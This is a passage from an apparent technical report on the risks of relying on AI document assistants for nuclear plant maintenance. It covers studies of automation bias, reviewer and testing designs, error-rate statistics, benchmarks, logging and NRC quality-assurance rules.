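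Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
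|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a plant could not identify its better reviewers from routine work. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but still misjudged more than half of those images. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training in radiology gave strong protection, and calls for larger studies to confirm the result.

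*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tested a remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

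The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it does not show which of them helped. For the mechanic, a traffic light based on the retrieved passages could show green for "85 newton metres" if all three models had read only revision 7.

### What makes the bias worse

A language model writes a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who used fluent AI assistance believed they understood a subject well but had learned the least. Engineers who review a polished draft might likewise overestimate how well they understand it.

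Rare errors probably make reviewers less alert, although the evidence is indirect. In Skitka's study, the aid gave the right instruction 94% of the time, and the students followed most of the wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. If a mechanic asks three questions per shift and 1.2% of the answers are wrong, as in the earlier example of an automatic checker, the mechanic will see a wrong answer about once in 28 shifts. After a month of correct answers, few people would check a new answer against the procedure as carefully as on the first day.

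*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) examined how time pressure affects experts' use of AI estimates. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and again two weeks later with an AI estimate. Both times, half of the images had a time limit. AI improved the experts' results overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert whose first assessment had been right accepted a wrong AI estimate. The time limit did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Other studies it cites disagree about whether people under time pressure rely more or less on automation.

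People who see the machine's answer first may also use it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

Here, I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI gives 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, ω is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own initial estimate, and more so under time pressure.

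They interpret this as anchoring, but giving equal weight to two equally good estimates is sensible, so the 7% is better evidence of harm. Anchoring also matters more for some plant tasks than others. An engineer estimating how worn a seal is might move towards the AI's figure, but a mechanic who sees 70 in one place and 85 in another will choose one of them rather than set the wrench to 77.5.

### How far the medical results carry over

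An error in the torque should be easier for the mechanic to catch than an error in a diagnosis, because the torque is a number in a document, while a diagnosis requires judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. A link to the right line of revision 8 is one of the easiest explanations to check. Reviewing a troubleshooting plan or a licence draft is much more like making a diagnosis, so the medical results apply more closely there.

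The participants and their tasks also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care about the result, or experts in tasks unlike their own work. The bias was much weaker when experts did their real job, and all four studies that found no bias had experts doing such tasks.

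*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. Physicians who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that could hardly be told apart from those of physicians without one, so they were probably not copying the chatbot. However, the comparison does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

These findings are a good reason to expect a smaller effect in a plant than the 28 points estimated from the 2025 trial, but not to ignore the effect. Dratsch's radiologists were experts doing their ordinary work of reading mammograms, and the pilots were flying simulated aircraft with familiar controls. The problem is not confined to doctors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

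Two other differences between the trials and plant work may affect the bias in opposite directions. In the trials, between 30 and 50% of the later suggestions or cases contained errors, so participants had more chances to become suspicious than a mechanic who rarely sees one. But no patient or machine was at risk, and people may be more careful when their mistakes have consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the bias seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A plant therefore has to measure the bias in its own reviewers instead of relying on a percentage from medicine.

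### Whether people open the source

A citation can raise trust even if nobody opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 online participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants received links that a search engine had found for the answer, and others received random links from earlier participants' questions.

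Answers with citations received significantly higher trust ratings than answers without them. Answers with five citations were not trusted significantly more than answers with one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that they still raised it compared with none. The software added all the citations after the chatbot had written its answer, so even the relevant ones were not evidence that the chatbot had used.

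Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who had citations, 83 checked at least one during the session. Moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, counted as a check even if the participant never opened the page.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have revealed bad links, or people who already had doubts may have checked more often. Answers with random links that people checked had an average rating of 7.55, which is not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Most participants did not check, but a bad citation seems to stop raising trust once someone checks it.

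The 9.8% is a poor estimate for a plant. The participants asked whatever they liked and faced no consequences for a wrong answer, while a mechanic is supposed to work from the procedure. But technicians also seem to skip sources. Ha and colleagues cite several studies in which aircraft technicians started work without reading the whole maintenance manual because of schedule pressure, poor layout or confidence in their own experience. A plant's own logs would give a better estimate, especially if they record how long each procedure stays open.

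### Four ways to organise the review

A reviewer can write down an answer before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy at West Point and of the general public made an identification before seeing AI advice. They switched to a wrong answer on that advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. These rates are far below the failure rates of Dratsch's radiologists, but the tasks and counting methods differ too much to attribute the difference to the order alone.

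The method has a flaw when used for a torque lookup: a mechanic who remembers the old torque will write 85, see "85 newton metres" from revision 7, and become more confident in the wrong value. It works better for reviewing a draft. Before reading revision 9 of the procedure, an engineer could list the hazards of the job and the conditions on each step, then look for them in the draft, which is also a practical way to find omissions.

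Siddique has a theory of why this order matters in safety engineering. When engineers start from an AI's analysis, it frames what they consider, shifts their attention to checking what it contains, makes them doubt findings of their own that it lacks, and leads managers to allow less time. Siddique treats each effect as a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the engineer's normal ability to find problems. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 80% of the hazards, and each factor is 0.8. The share the engineer finds then falls to 0.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 33%. If the engineer and the AI work separately and someone merges their results, only the time factor applies, and the engineer finds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

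The factors of 0.8 are invented for this example, and Siddique's own values are estimates. For example, Siddique estimates that engineers who review AI output spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking it and the rest looking for what it missed. The theory gives a plausible explanation for missed hazards, but nobody should use it to predict how many a particular team will miss.

The software can withhold the torque value until the mechanic opens the procedure, or it can show the page beside the answer. Skitka's other studies give some support for showing the two together. In one, 61 students imagined that they were shift supervisors at a nuclear plant. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating, and the students knew how reliable each one was. They saw both readings and showed no general preference for the computer. They did prefer whichever source indicated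 a shutdown, especially when the danger of doing nothing was high.

These were choices on paper, without the distractions of a shift. In Skitka's flying task, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. A mechanic could likewise open page 12 because the software requires it and close it without reading it.

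Extra work can discourage checking. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers review AI-extracted figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, a task close to checking a torque value. When participants had to enter a correction for every error they reported, they accepted more wrong figures. A plant should therefore let a mechanic report a suspect answer with one click and leave the correction to someone else. In the same study, bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

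A second qualified person can independently verify a torque value by finding it in the current procedure without seeing the first person's result. If each person would miss 10% of errors, and they miss them independently, both will miss only 1%. If the second person sees the assistant's answer and makes the same mistake for the same reason, the share missed by both could remain close to 10%.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs of students who shared an aid. Both students in a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the one acting as co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. The pairs followed about as many wrong instructions as the students who worked alone. This suggests that a plant gains little by having two people look at the same screen. The study did not test independent verification, because both students in a pair used the same aid.

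The same study compared three kinds of training.

| What students learned before the task | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, because people tend to rely too much on such aids and make these particular errors | 2.59 |

Only the last version made a significant difference, and even then students followed more than two in five wrong instructions. It also did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert. Teaching mechanics about automation bias may therefore help them question a wrong torque but do little to help them notice a missing pressure warning.

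**Inserted errors.** A plant can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting known ones and counting how many they find. The experiments with doctors show that this measurement works. The errors should include superseded revisions and missing conditions as well as wrong digits, since a reviewer may be good at catching one kind and poor at another.

The sample of planted errors has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 27 of 30, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98%. If they catch 270 of 300, the interval narrows to about 86 to 93%. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. In Skitka's first study, students who believed the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, although this correlation doesn't prove that the belief was the cause.

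An incorrect torque value planted as a test must never reach a real valve. The plant could run the tests on training terminals or drafts, or reveal each planted error before the mechanic can start the work. Staff may also resent the tests if managers use the results to punish individuals.

### When review uses up the time saved

If review takes longer than the time the assistant saves, the old method is faster. In Ontario Power Generation's pilot, the assistant cut the median task time from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, which leaves about 5.9 minutes for review. This is a rough estimate, because medians do not add up exactly and employees may have checked some sources during the timed tasks.

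Suppose the mechanic needs one minute to open the procedure and confirm the revision, half a minute to compare the torque, and four minutes to read the surrounding section and look for notices. The review takes 5.5 minutes and leaves a saving of 24 seconds. If the mechanic skips the last step, the saving rises to 4 minutes 24 seconds, but nobody has checked for the missing gasket condition.

| Design | Assumed extra time per lookup | Effect on the saving of 5.9 minutes |
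|---|---|---|
| Writing down a judgement first | 1 minute | Leaves 4.9 minutes |
| Opening the source and comparing the torque | 1.5 minutes | Leaves 4.4 minutes |
| All four checks by the mechanic | 5.5 minutes | Leaves 0.4 minutes |
| Independent verification by manual search | 14.2 minutes | Adds 8.3 minutes to the old method |
| One planted error per 100 lookups, at 10 minutes each | 6 seconds | Leaves 5.8 minutes |

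The average saving disappears if a second person verifies about 42% of the answers (5.9 ÷ 14.2). If the mechanic also does all four checks every time, the saving disappears at about 3%. A plant would then have to reserve the second person for jobs where an error could injure someone or disable safety equipment.

If a job required independent verification before the plant introduced the assistant, using the assistant for one of the two searches saves 5.9 minutes. Two manual searches take 28.4 minutes, while one with the assistant and one without it take 22.5. The second person still works from the source.

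For drafts, the limit depends on how much of the reasoning the reviewer repeats. One careful reading of the 208-page licence draft would take the 52 hours estimated earlier, much less than the weeks a team would need to write it. An engineer who first analysed every hazard from scratch could use up most of the time saved.

The time saved may also be smaller than expected, even without extra review. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 physicians who worked through cases with or without a language model. Cases typically took eight to nine minutes. Physicians with the model spent an estimated 82 seconds less on each one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model did not significantly improve their reasoning either.

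The assistant can still be worth using when expert review takes up all the time it saves. Ha and colleagues cite estimates that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40% of their time searching for or consulting maintenance information. If the assistant immediately shows the current procedure to a technician who would have skipped the manual, the job may take as long as before but rely less on memory.

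### "Always validating"

The people who introduce these tools say that experts check the output. Nicholas Buggs, chief enterprise architect in the information office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told a symposium in March 2026 that subject matter experts are involved throughout. FedScoop quotes him as saying, "We're always validating, always looking at the outputs." He was describing the regulator's own use of AI, not its use in a plant's maintenance shop.

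It would be unfair to treat Buggs's description of a practice as a measured claim. But the physicians in the 2025 trial were also trained to evaluate AI output and free to ignore it, and their scores still fell. An organisation that says it always validates answers could support this by reporting the share of answers for which someone opened the source and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. The first figure is not enough alone, because opening a source does not show that someone checked the answer against it.

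The "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT" note on Austin's slides about NIVA is more candid, and warned an audience of regulators and industry staff not to take the screenshots as correct. But a similar note would probably do little to warn workers, since the word "Verify" on every message made no difference to Skitka's students. The traffic lights in the later medical trial varied from one recommendation to the next, and the physicians who saw them did better. A warning that is the same on every answer doesn't help the mechanic decide which answers need the longest check.

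## Testing the safeguards together

The number of wrong answers that get past both a plant's automatic checker and its reviewers depends on whether they miss the same errors. The plant can't work out this number just from how many wrong answers the checker flags and how many planted errors the reviewers find.

### Two good scores and an unknown total

Suppose the system gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Citation checking catches 60% of the wrong answers and lets 200 through. If reviewers catch 70% of those 200, then 60 wrong answers get past both, or 0.6% of all answers. As a formula:

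share wrong and uncaught = e × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and r is the share of the remaining wrong answers that reviewers catch.

The usual mistake is to estimate r from a test that included errors of every kind. The errors left after a citation check are mostly hard to spot, such as a torque from a superseded revision or a missing condition. A reviewer who compares the answer with the cited page will often miss them for the same reason the software did. If reviewers catch only 30% of the 200, then 140 get through, and the share is 1.4% instead of 0.6%.

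Testing the reviewers separately could not distinguish these two cases, because the table shows the reviewers scoring 70% in both cases when they see all 500 wrong answers without help from the software.

| Wrong answers | Number | Reviewers catch, if the catches are independent | Reviewers catch, if the same errors are hard for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the citation check catches | 300 | 210 | 290 |
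| Those the citation check misses | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Wrong and uncaught by either | | 60 (0.6%) | 140 (1.4%) |

If the software catches 60% of errors and the reviewers catch 70%, the share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught could be anywhere from 0 to 1.5%. It is zero if the reviewers' 350 catches include all 200 errors that the software misses. It is 1.5% if they include all 300 errors that the software catches, because the reviewers then catch only 50 of the other 200, leaving 150 uncaught.

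Adding the checker may also make the reviewers less careful. It lowers the share of wrong answers they see from one in 20 to about one in 48, and people tend to become less alert when errors are rare. A mechanic who knows that software has already checked the answer may also read the source less closely. A catch rate measured before the plant installed the checker could therefore overstate the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch afterwards.

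The plant can avoid guessing by testing the safeguards in sequence. Engineers insert errors into answers and run the answers through the checker. They then show reviewers only the answers that pass, on the normal screen and with the normal amount of time. This takes more inserted errors than testing the reviewers alone. If the checker stops 60%, engineers have to insert 750 errors for 300 to reach the reviewers.

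They should also record the kind of each error and which safeguard, if any, caught it. If 100 of the 140 uncaught errors came from superseded revisions, a rule that blocks those revisions would reduce the rate of uncaught errors from 1.4% to 0.4%. A second reviewer using the same screen would probably reduce it much less.

### How many questions a claim needs

Suppose a supplier tests its system on 50 questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The system in the worse case above, with an error rate of 1.4%, would therefore have a 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%, chance of passing this test.

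If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Answers tested, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
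|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of answers are wrong, a test therefore needs about 3,000 answers without an error. With one error it needs about 4,750 answers, and with two it needs about 6,300. Even at 0.1%, a plant where staff ask 500 questions a day would get one wrong answer every two days on average.

The rule requires the questions to be independent and representative. A system that has the wrong revision of a procedure will probably get every rewording of a question about it wrong, so 3,000 questions made by wording one question per procedure in ten ways, for 300 procedures, may provide little more evidence than 300 questions. The set is also unrepresentative if its questions copy the wording of the procedures. If engineers find errors, correct the system and run the same questions again, a clean second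 result shows only that they fixed those errors, and they need new questions to test for others.

Software can run a test of this size unattended. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a test of search systems for a particle accelerator facility. Evaluating five systems on 50 questions took about 5,000 calls to language models, or about 20 for each answer. At that rate, testing one system on 3,000 questions would take about 60,000 calls.

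People's time is the greater burden. If experts need 20 minutes to write and agree on each reference answer, 3,000 answers take 1,000 hours. Testing the whole chain, including the reviewer, adds to that time. At the 8.3 minutes per task in Ontario Power Generation's pilot, 3,000 lookups would take mechanics 415 hours.

Few maintenance shops could do this alone, but a large operator could divide the work. Constellation Energy, which uses NIVA, has 26 reactors according to Atomic Canyon, so each reactor would need to contribute about 115 questions. But the resulting error rate would be an average across plants, and a plant with badly labelled records could have a much higher rate.

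### Weighing errors by their consequences

In an error rate, a wrong form number counts as much as a wrong torque on a safety valve. When the plant compares two versions of its system over 10,000 answers, it could count each serious error as 500 minor ones.

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Error rate | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 98 | 2 | 1.0% | 1,098 |
| Version B | 30 | 10 | 0.4% | 5,030 |

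Version B makes fewer than half as many errors but is much more dangerous. The weight of 500 is arbitrary, and engineers could easily disagree about it. Here the disagreement would not matter, because version A is better for any weight above 8.5.

When errors are weighted, a large enough reduction in minor errors can offset an additional serious one. A plant could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each class of error, such as 1% for background reading and 0.1% for values that someone will apply to safety equipment. The scoring should also count wrong refusals, usually as minor errors, though one could be serious if operators need the answer during a leak.

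Separate limits for each class of question require a larger test. If one question in 20 concerns safety equipment, a representative test of 3,000 contains 150 of them. Even with no errors among those 150, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 2%, twenty times the limit. The plant would have to collect 3,000 questions about safety equipment alone, plus a smaller sample of other questions.

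Engineers should assign the class before they see the system's answer, based on what could happen if someone acted on a mistake. Otherwise, a team under pressure to launch the system may find reasons to call an awkward error minor.

### What belongs in the test set

Testing only routine lookups would miss most of the failures described so far, so a plant or maintenance shop should also test at least five harder kinds of question.

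| Kind of question | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded revision | "What is the bolt torque for CV114?", with revisions 7 and 8 both in the corpus | 70 newton metres, from revision 8 |
| No answer in the corpus | "When do I retighten the bolts?" | No interval found |
| Conflicting documents | Revision 8 gives 70, and a current bulletin from the valve's maker gives 75 | Both figures with their sources, and advice to contact engineering |
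| Table | The torque for steel tubing, where the next column is for another metal | The value from the steel column, with its unit |
| Answer in an exception | "What torque do I use with the old gasket?" | Stop and contact engineering |

The best source of test questions is what staff have asked, including their abbreviations and missing tags. The accelerator facility used real questions only as examples of style. Its developers gave a language model five of them and a full record, such as a logbook entry about an unplanned beam shutdown, and had it write a question and answer. This produces a test quickly, but a question written from a record in the corpus always has an answer there. It also cannot test whether the system notices that another record contradicts the first. People therefore have to add questions about missing and conflicting documents themselves.

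A test set with many hard questions will make the system look worse than it is in daily use. Suppose it gets 10% of questions about revised procedures wrong and 1% of the others. If half the test questions concern revised procedures, the error rate on the test is 5.5%. If only 5% of the real questions in the plant's logs concern them, the expected error rate in use is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%. The plant should report the rate for each kind of question as well as the weighted average, because the mix changes during an outage.

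### Who writes the reference answers

The people who write the reference answers should be qualified to do the work in question. For the torque, they could be a maintenance planner and the engineer responsible for the valve. Each would write an answer from the controlled documents without seeing the other's answer or the system's. Neither should work for the supplier. A language model should not make the final judgment, because it could misread a table in the same way as the system under test.

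When the two answers differ, the engineers should first find out why. If one person used an old revision, the current revision determines the answer. If both read the same sentence differently, the owner of the procedure has to decide what it means. If the text is ambiguous, the system's correct response is to report the ambiguity until the plant rewrites the procedure. Dropping every disputed question would make the test easier, since people and software are likely to have trouble with the same passages.

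The plant should also publish how often its experts disagreed. If they remain divided on 3% of the questions, the test cannot support a claim about an error rate of 0.1%.

A reference answer works better as a list of facts than as a sample sentence. For the torque question, an answer must contain "70 newton metres", "new gasket only" and the pressure warning, and must not contain "85". The accelerator test uses a similar method, with an average of 6.3 facts per question and a language model that judges whether each fact is present. The facts need different weights, because under equal weighting an answer with five out of six facts scores 83% even if the missing fact is the pressure warning. For a plant, an answer that omits any fact that affects safety should fail.

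The grader also has to check whether the answer came from the documents. Jeon and colleagues recommend scoring correctness and support from the retrieved text separately, because in their NuScale test either score alone was misleading about answers that matter in a safety review. They also recommend that a person verify correct answers when the system did not retrieve enough evidence for them.

Each reference answer should state the revision it is based on. Otherwise, when revision 9 changes the torque, the test would mark the right answer as wrong. The plant should also withhold some questions from the supplier and its own developers, so that nobody can adjust the system to fit them.

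### The Idaho benchmark

The nuclear industry could share some of this work. In September 2025, Atomic Canyon (2025) announced a partnership with Idaho National Laboratory to build what it called the first comprehensive set of benchmarks for RAG systems and language models in nuclear work. The tasks would cover document retrieval, regulatory compliance checks and technical questions. The laboratory would provide nuclear specialists and selected public data, and the company would write the evaluation software.

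The partners planned to release the data, definitions, scoring criteria and software under open-source licences, along with a technical summary. They allowed six months, which would have ended in March 2026. The announcement contains no test questions, scores or error rates, so it is evidence of what the partners intended to measure, not of how well any product works.

As announced, the benchmark would cover only part of what a plant needs to test. It is for systems that search public nuclear documents, although the announcement describes the difficulty as handling public documents together with a plant's own data. A high score could show that a product finds the right regulatory guide, but the mechanic's procedure is not public, so the plant would still need its own questions about revisions 7 and 8.

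Another concern is that a supplier that helps choose the tasks and writes the scoring software can favour its own product without meaning to. Atomic Canyon, for instance, could do so by choosing documents like the NRC records on which it trained FERMI. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes Lauderdale as saying that his company, as the leader in the field, had a responsibility to create the first benchmark. At the time, the company was in talks with utilities that run 40 to 50% of the US fleet, and its competitor Nuclearn had just raised $10.5 million.

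The laboratory's involvement and an open release would reduce this risk, because competitors could inspect the questions and rerun the scoring. But developers could train their models on the published questions, and later scores would then overstate how well the models handle new questions. A plant can use a public benchmark to reject weak products, and its own unpublished questions to decide whether to trust the one it buys.

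Another public test, *NuclearQAv2* (2026), has about 1,240 factual, quantitative and conceptual questions about nuclear engineering. Experts and language models produced the questions and answers together. With that many questions, a perfect score would give an upper bound of about 0.24% on the error rate. However, the test measures what a model knows about the field, so that bound would not apply to looking up a torque in a plant's procedures.

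### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the system as tested, so the plant should repeat the test when it changes the generator, the retriever, the prompts, the checker's threshold or the way it splits documents. If the supplier hosts the model, the plant needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce each new version and keep the old one available until the plant finishes retesting.

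Engineers should compare two versions of the system question by question and read every answer that has changed for the worse, because the total number of errors does not show which answers changed. Suppose the old and new versions each get 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, but 12 of the new version's errors are on questions that the old version answered correctly. The error rate is still 2%, yet mechanics who relied on those 12 answers will now get wrong ones.

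A plant may issue several revised procedures a day, too many to run a full test after each one. Each revision needs only a few questions about what changed. For example, before revision 8 takes effect, the software could submit the torque question in several wordings and check that the answer is 70, with the gasket condition, and that 85 no longer appears. If the test fails, the tool should open the procedure instead of answering until someone corrects the fault. The plant could run a full test every few months, or after a large change such as loading an archive of old records.

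When a system gains functions, its tests need new questions to cover them. Atomic Canyon plans to add features, modules and data sets to NIVA, and aims to begin a pilot of the troubleshooting assistant later in 2026.

### Logs that explain a wrong answer

Suppose an engineer finds a crushed gasket three weeks after a repair, and the mechanic remembers the tool giving a value of 85. The engineer asks the tool the same question and gets 70, because someone has since corrected the revision label. Without a record of the original answer, the engineer cannot tell whether the tool gave the wrong value or the mechanic misremembered it.

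To reconstruct the answer, the log needs:

- the question as typed, any rewritten version, and the time
- the versions of the model, prompt and index, and settings such as temperature
- the passages retrieved, with their revisions and order, including any that the software dropped for lack of space
- the full answer, the checker's scores and the threshold then in force
- which sources the mechanic opened, and for how long

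The log must store the answer, because a language model can produce a different one from the same input. The logged passages help locate the fault. If revision 8 is missing from them, the search failed. If it is there and the answer still gives 85, the generator or the checker failed. For an agent, the log must also include every intermediate search and summary.

### Reports and random checks

Staff need a quick way to report wrong answers, including near misses, in which someone noticed the error before acting on it. A near miss deserves the same investigation as an error that damaged a gasket, because the next mechanic may not notice the mistake. The plant can use the logs to find and warn everyone else who received the same answer. Engineers can then add the question to the test set to check whether the error returns.

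Mechanics can report only the errors they notice, so the number of reports doesn't measure the error rate. A fall in reports could mean that the system has improved or that mechanics have stopped checking. To tell which, an expert can grade a random sample of real answers. Suppose the sample contains ten wrong answers, and mechanics had reported two of them. This suggests that mechanics report about one error in five, so 30 reports in a month would suggest about 150 wrong answers. This estimate is very rough because the sample contains only ten errors, but it is more informative than the number of reports alone.

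Random checks after the launch also add to the evidence gathered before it. At 60 answers a week, an expert grades 3,000 in 50 weeks. Finding no errors in them would support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1%, but only if the system stayed the same throughout. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version gets about 780 graded answers, and finding no errors in those would support a claimed error rate of about 0.4% at best.

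## What regulators require and who is responsible

A plant can choose to run all these tests and random checks, but whether a regulator can require them depends mostly on how staff use the tool's answers. Rules for nuclear plants, aircraft maintenance and medicine are generally less strict for a tool that only helps a qualified person find information than for one whose output becomes part of a safety decision or record.

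### When a search result becomes an instruction

The same assistant can fall on either side of this line.

| What happens to the answer | Role of the output |
|---|---|
| The mechanic follows the link to revision 8 and works from the procedure | Help in finding a document |
| The mechanic reads "70 newton metres" and sets the wrench without opening the procedure | An unapproved instruction |
| The mechanic copies "70" from the summary into the record of the finished job | Part of a safety record |
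| An engineer pastes the summary into a draft of revision 9 | Part of a controlled document, once the plant approves it |
| An engineer relies on the summary to decide that the new gasket needs no approval from the regulator | Part of a safety decision |

The software is the same in the first two rows, but in the second the mechanic used a search result as an instruction, without opening the procedure. A supplier or plant therefore cannot determine how the output will be used just by calling the product a search tool or putting "for information only" on the screen.

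According to *Status report on regulatory criteria*, nuclear plants in 2023 used AI for work that was not classed as safety-related. A document search tool would normally be classed the same way, because it does not cool the reactor or shut it down. But that classification applies to the tool, and a mechanic may use the tool's answer when working on a safety-related valve.

Some suppliers are already working on the kind of decision in the last row. The agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include a September 2025 talk by Brad Fox of Nuclearn about AI and "50.59 applicability". 10 CFR 50.59 determines when a plant may make a change without prior NRC approval. A wrong answer could let a plant make a change that the NRC should have reviewed first.

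### Quality assurance at US nuclear plants

The main US rules on how plants control such work are the 18 quality-assurance criteria in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* explains that plants must apply these criteria to activities that affect safety-related equipment. Tightening the valve's cover is such an activity if the valve is safety-related.

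In the Code of Federal Regulations, Criterion V of *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* requires plants to prescribe this work in documented instructions, procedures or drawings, and to follow them. The documents must include criteria for judging whether the work was done properly, such as a torque value. A mechanic who tightens the bolts to 85 newton metres because of a summary has broken this rule. So has one who tightens them to 70 from a summary without consulting the procedure, even though the torque is right.

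Criterion VI requires authorised staff to review and approve procedures, and any changes to them, before release, and requires people to use the approved versions where the work takes place. A language model writes a new summary for each question, so nobody can approve it before the mechanic reads it. Showing the mechanic the current page of revision 8 with the torque highlighted avoids this problem, as long as the page comes from the document-control system.

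Criterion II (CustomsMobile text, checked for updates in August 2026) requires a written quality-assurance programme for the whole life of the plant, with the amount of control depending on how important the equipment is to safety. These criteria do not mention language models, so a plant has to decide whether to treat its assistant as ordinary office software or bring it into the programme. Treating it as office software may be reasonable while licensing staff use it to search old public filings. Once mechanics use it for work on safety-related valves, the plant should at least have a written rule on what information they may take from it.

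Appendix B may soon become partly optional. A rule that the NRC proposed in 2026 would let plants choose a different, internationally aligned quality standard. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* describes a new appendix of "streamlined" criteria and changes to 10 CFR 50.59. Plants could change some methods of analysis without NRC review only if they had an acceptable programme for verifying and validating those methods and measuring their uncertainty.

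The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wants to go further. *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, by its director Richter (2026), argues that Appendix B has hardly changed since 1970 and rewards paperwork over performance. Richter proposes that the NRC require a quality management system, let companies choose a recognised standard, and judge companies by their results. His main evidence concerns spare parts that plants buy commercially and then qualify for nuclear use, so it does not show that the rules on procedures have failed. Overseeing a document assistant by its results would require published error rates, which Neutron and NIVA still lack.

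### The NRC's position in late 2026

On a page it last reviewed on 5 November 2026, the NRC says its existing rules and guides are generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance could help in some areas. The page covers all kinds of AI and does not specifically address document assistants at plants, so a plant that introduces one has to work out for itself how the general rules apply.

The NRC's current documents often use the term "super intelligence". NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", and that both refer to the same technologies. These documents may therefore describe even a simple search tool as "super intelligence".

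The conclusion that the rules are sufficient comes from an NRC-sponsored study by the Southwest Research Institute. The study began in June 2023 and was published in October 2024, ten months before Diablo Canyon's staff began using Neutron regularly. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations.

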